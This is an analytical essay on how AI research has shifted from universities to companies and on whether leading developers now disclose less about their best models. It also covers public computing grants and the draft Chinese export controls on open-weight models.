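In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far universities had fallen behind companies. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Ahmed and colleagues worry that companies will neglect work that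 benefits the public but makes no money.

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. By their count, university teams without company collaborators produced about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% a decade later. Many academics had turned to studying models that companies had trained and released. Besiroglu and colleagues expect influential models to receive less independent scrutiny as a result.

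Later figures fit this pattern. For example, only one of the 95 notable models of 2025 was academic. But we can't tell from these counts which research never happened. The public projects are more direct evidence that priorities differ. BigScience let fluent speakers add their languages to BLOOM's training text, and the Apertus team left out websites that had objected to AI crawlers. No large company in the earlier cases made both choices. The neglect of some languages is a weaker argument against companies as such, because Naver built a strong Korean model for commercial reasons. The problem for those languages is that most of the leading companies come from two countries.

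The evidence on checking models is stronger. A member of OpenAI's policy team told the researcher Toby Shevlane that outsiders who used GPT-3 through the API could not inspect its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), remove layers or train it further without restrictions. The lag on private benchmarks is nearly twice the lag on public ones, which is a good reason not to rely on results that developers could have tuned their models to produce.

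Open weights let outsiders examine a model's internals, but only while companies choose to provide them. Meta had let the public download several earlier models, but when it introduced Muse Spark in April 2026, it offered the model only through an API, according to Epoch AI. A university group that builds its research on one company's open models has no say in such a decision, just as it had no say in whether CoreWeave or Zhipu.AI would sponsor a training run.

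Scrutiny of these models depends more on whether independent researchers can get the weights, training details and enough computing power to study them than on how many organizations build them. Another company with a closed model would be just as hard to check. A government could require the few companies it already watches to provide some of these resources.

### Did the leading developers publish less?

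In 2022 Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers of language models would publish less, on average, than in the previous three years. He had Google, DeepMind and OpenAI in mind. (Google merged its main AI laboratory with DeepMind in 2023.) He expected them to become more secretive because they would want to protect their lead and commercial secrets, avoid attracting regulation, and keep powerful models from people who would misuse them.

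According to Stanford HAI's AI Index, developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models in 2025 through an API and released 80 (84%) without the training code. Cottier thought that having training code would have saved EleutherAI two months. These figures cover one year and many developers, so they can't show whether the leaders changed.

Developers had published the design, training method and main settings of every model in Cottier's case studies, including GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM. Less than three months after his forecast, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and training text. It cited competition and safety, both of which were on Cottier's list of reasons. Epoch AI's May 2026 data has no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7, but it has fairly reliable figures for several Chinese open models.

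The record on weights is mixed. OpenAI publicly released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google does so for its Gemma models. Neither company had released the weights of a general language model near GPT-3's scale in 2022. But two days after gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a closed model that scores 9 points higher on Epoch's index. The companies now release the weights of more models but disclose much less about their best ones. Cottier's forecast was right about disclosure, which matters most to someone trying to build a rival or check a claim.

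He also expected other developers to react against this secrecy. He gave a 70% chance that, over the next five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and want to spread what it had built. The prediction has held so far. He named Meta as a candidate, but by 2026 Chinese companies had largely taken over the role.

The Chinese companies that publish their models seem to do so mainly for commercial reasons. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that openness cost these companies revenue but won them trust and users around the world. Commercial reasons can also lead a company to stop publishing. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that Alibaba had kept some of its models closed as a business decision.

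### Public computing or money for companies

Governments that don't want to depend on such decisions can give researchers computing time or put money into companies. The two approaches tend to produce different kinds of release.

Researchers with a computing grant have no product to protect, and the funder can ask them to publish. Such projects in Switzerland and France released their weights, code and much of the information about their training text. Companies have to earn their money back, but a state can attach conditions to its support for them too. South Korea's contest asked companies for open-source terms in return for chips. But the government will also hold equity stakes through the country's larger frontier programme, and its share of the profits will give it a reason to let a company keep a valuable model closed.

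State ownership doesn't always have that effect. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and intends to keep publishing its weights. It can afford to because it expects state support. AI21 Labs, a private startup that had to sell access to its model, did not release the weights. A developer's need for revenue seems to be a better guide to what it will release than whether it is a company.

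Public computing can also support work other than training new models. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend that governments give academics more of it but prioritize research on safety, security and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside). They also suggest controlled access to companies' models and audits by outsiders. Such work costs little compared with training. At Cottier's valuation, the French computing grant for BLOOM would have paid for a year's rental of 39 of the servers he priced for running the model.

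Both sides of the argument about concentration can accept this part of public computing. Cottier wanted fewer organisations near the lead, but he also wanted outsiders to scrutinise them and supported some research elsewhere, mainly on making AI safe. A country that wants a model in its own language, or one that no foreign company can withdraw, still has to pay to train it.

Companies also have some influence over public computing. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give academics access to computing, and NVIDIA and Microsoft were among the companies that donated to it.

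### When a government controls the release

A government can sometimes reverse a company's decision to release a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Both models went offline worldwide for a time because there was no immediate way to verify users' locations. The government later eased the limits on Fable, but Mythos remained available only to selected American organisations. A government can restrict a closed model after its release because every user goes through the company's servers. It can't recall downloaded weights, so it has to restrict an open model before release.

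China began to consider doing so that summer. Officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The limits could have covered open and closed models, including ones not yet released. At the Shanghai conference the same month, heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their weights. He thought they might not have known about the plans, officials might have disagreed among themselves, or the limits might be narrower than reported.

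On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries then published a draft that was narrower than a ban. It would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds for large models as 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The rules would not cover access through an API. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

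The reports differ on how the thresholds relate to training data. Shivam describes the thresholds as applying in addition to a rule on models trained with "important" Chinese data, meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times says a model is covered only if it was trained on such data and also passes a size or ranking threshold. If the Straits Times is right, a developer could avoid the controls by not training on such data.

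The commerce ministry says it wants to encourage open-source development. According to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state-run Global Times, technology that is already public would be exempt, and exports for open-source development would get automatic licences once the exporter had registered them. A new model's weights are not public until the developer releases them, so the exemption would cover models that are already public, but a new model above the thresholds would still need a licence, even if it were granted automatically.

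ChinaTalk reports that exporters had to start registering all 40 technologies immediately, before the rules were final, including exports already under way, and that no earlier revision of the list had come with such a system. It is less clear whether posting weights online publicly counts as an export. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is letting open models keep flowing while making clear that it can stop them. That is the most reasonable reading, since a government that automatically approves every registered release can later stop approving some of them.

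Much depends on which threshold the ministries enforce. The compute threshold is about 17 times the compute used for Kimi K2.5, so it would not cover most recent Chinese open models if they used similar amounts. The parameter threshold already covers Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which would also exceed the parameter threshold.
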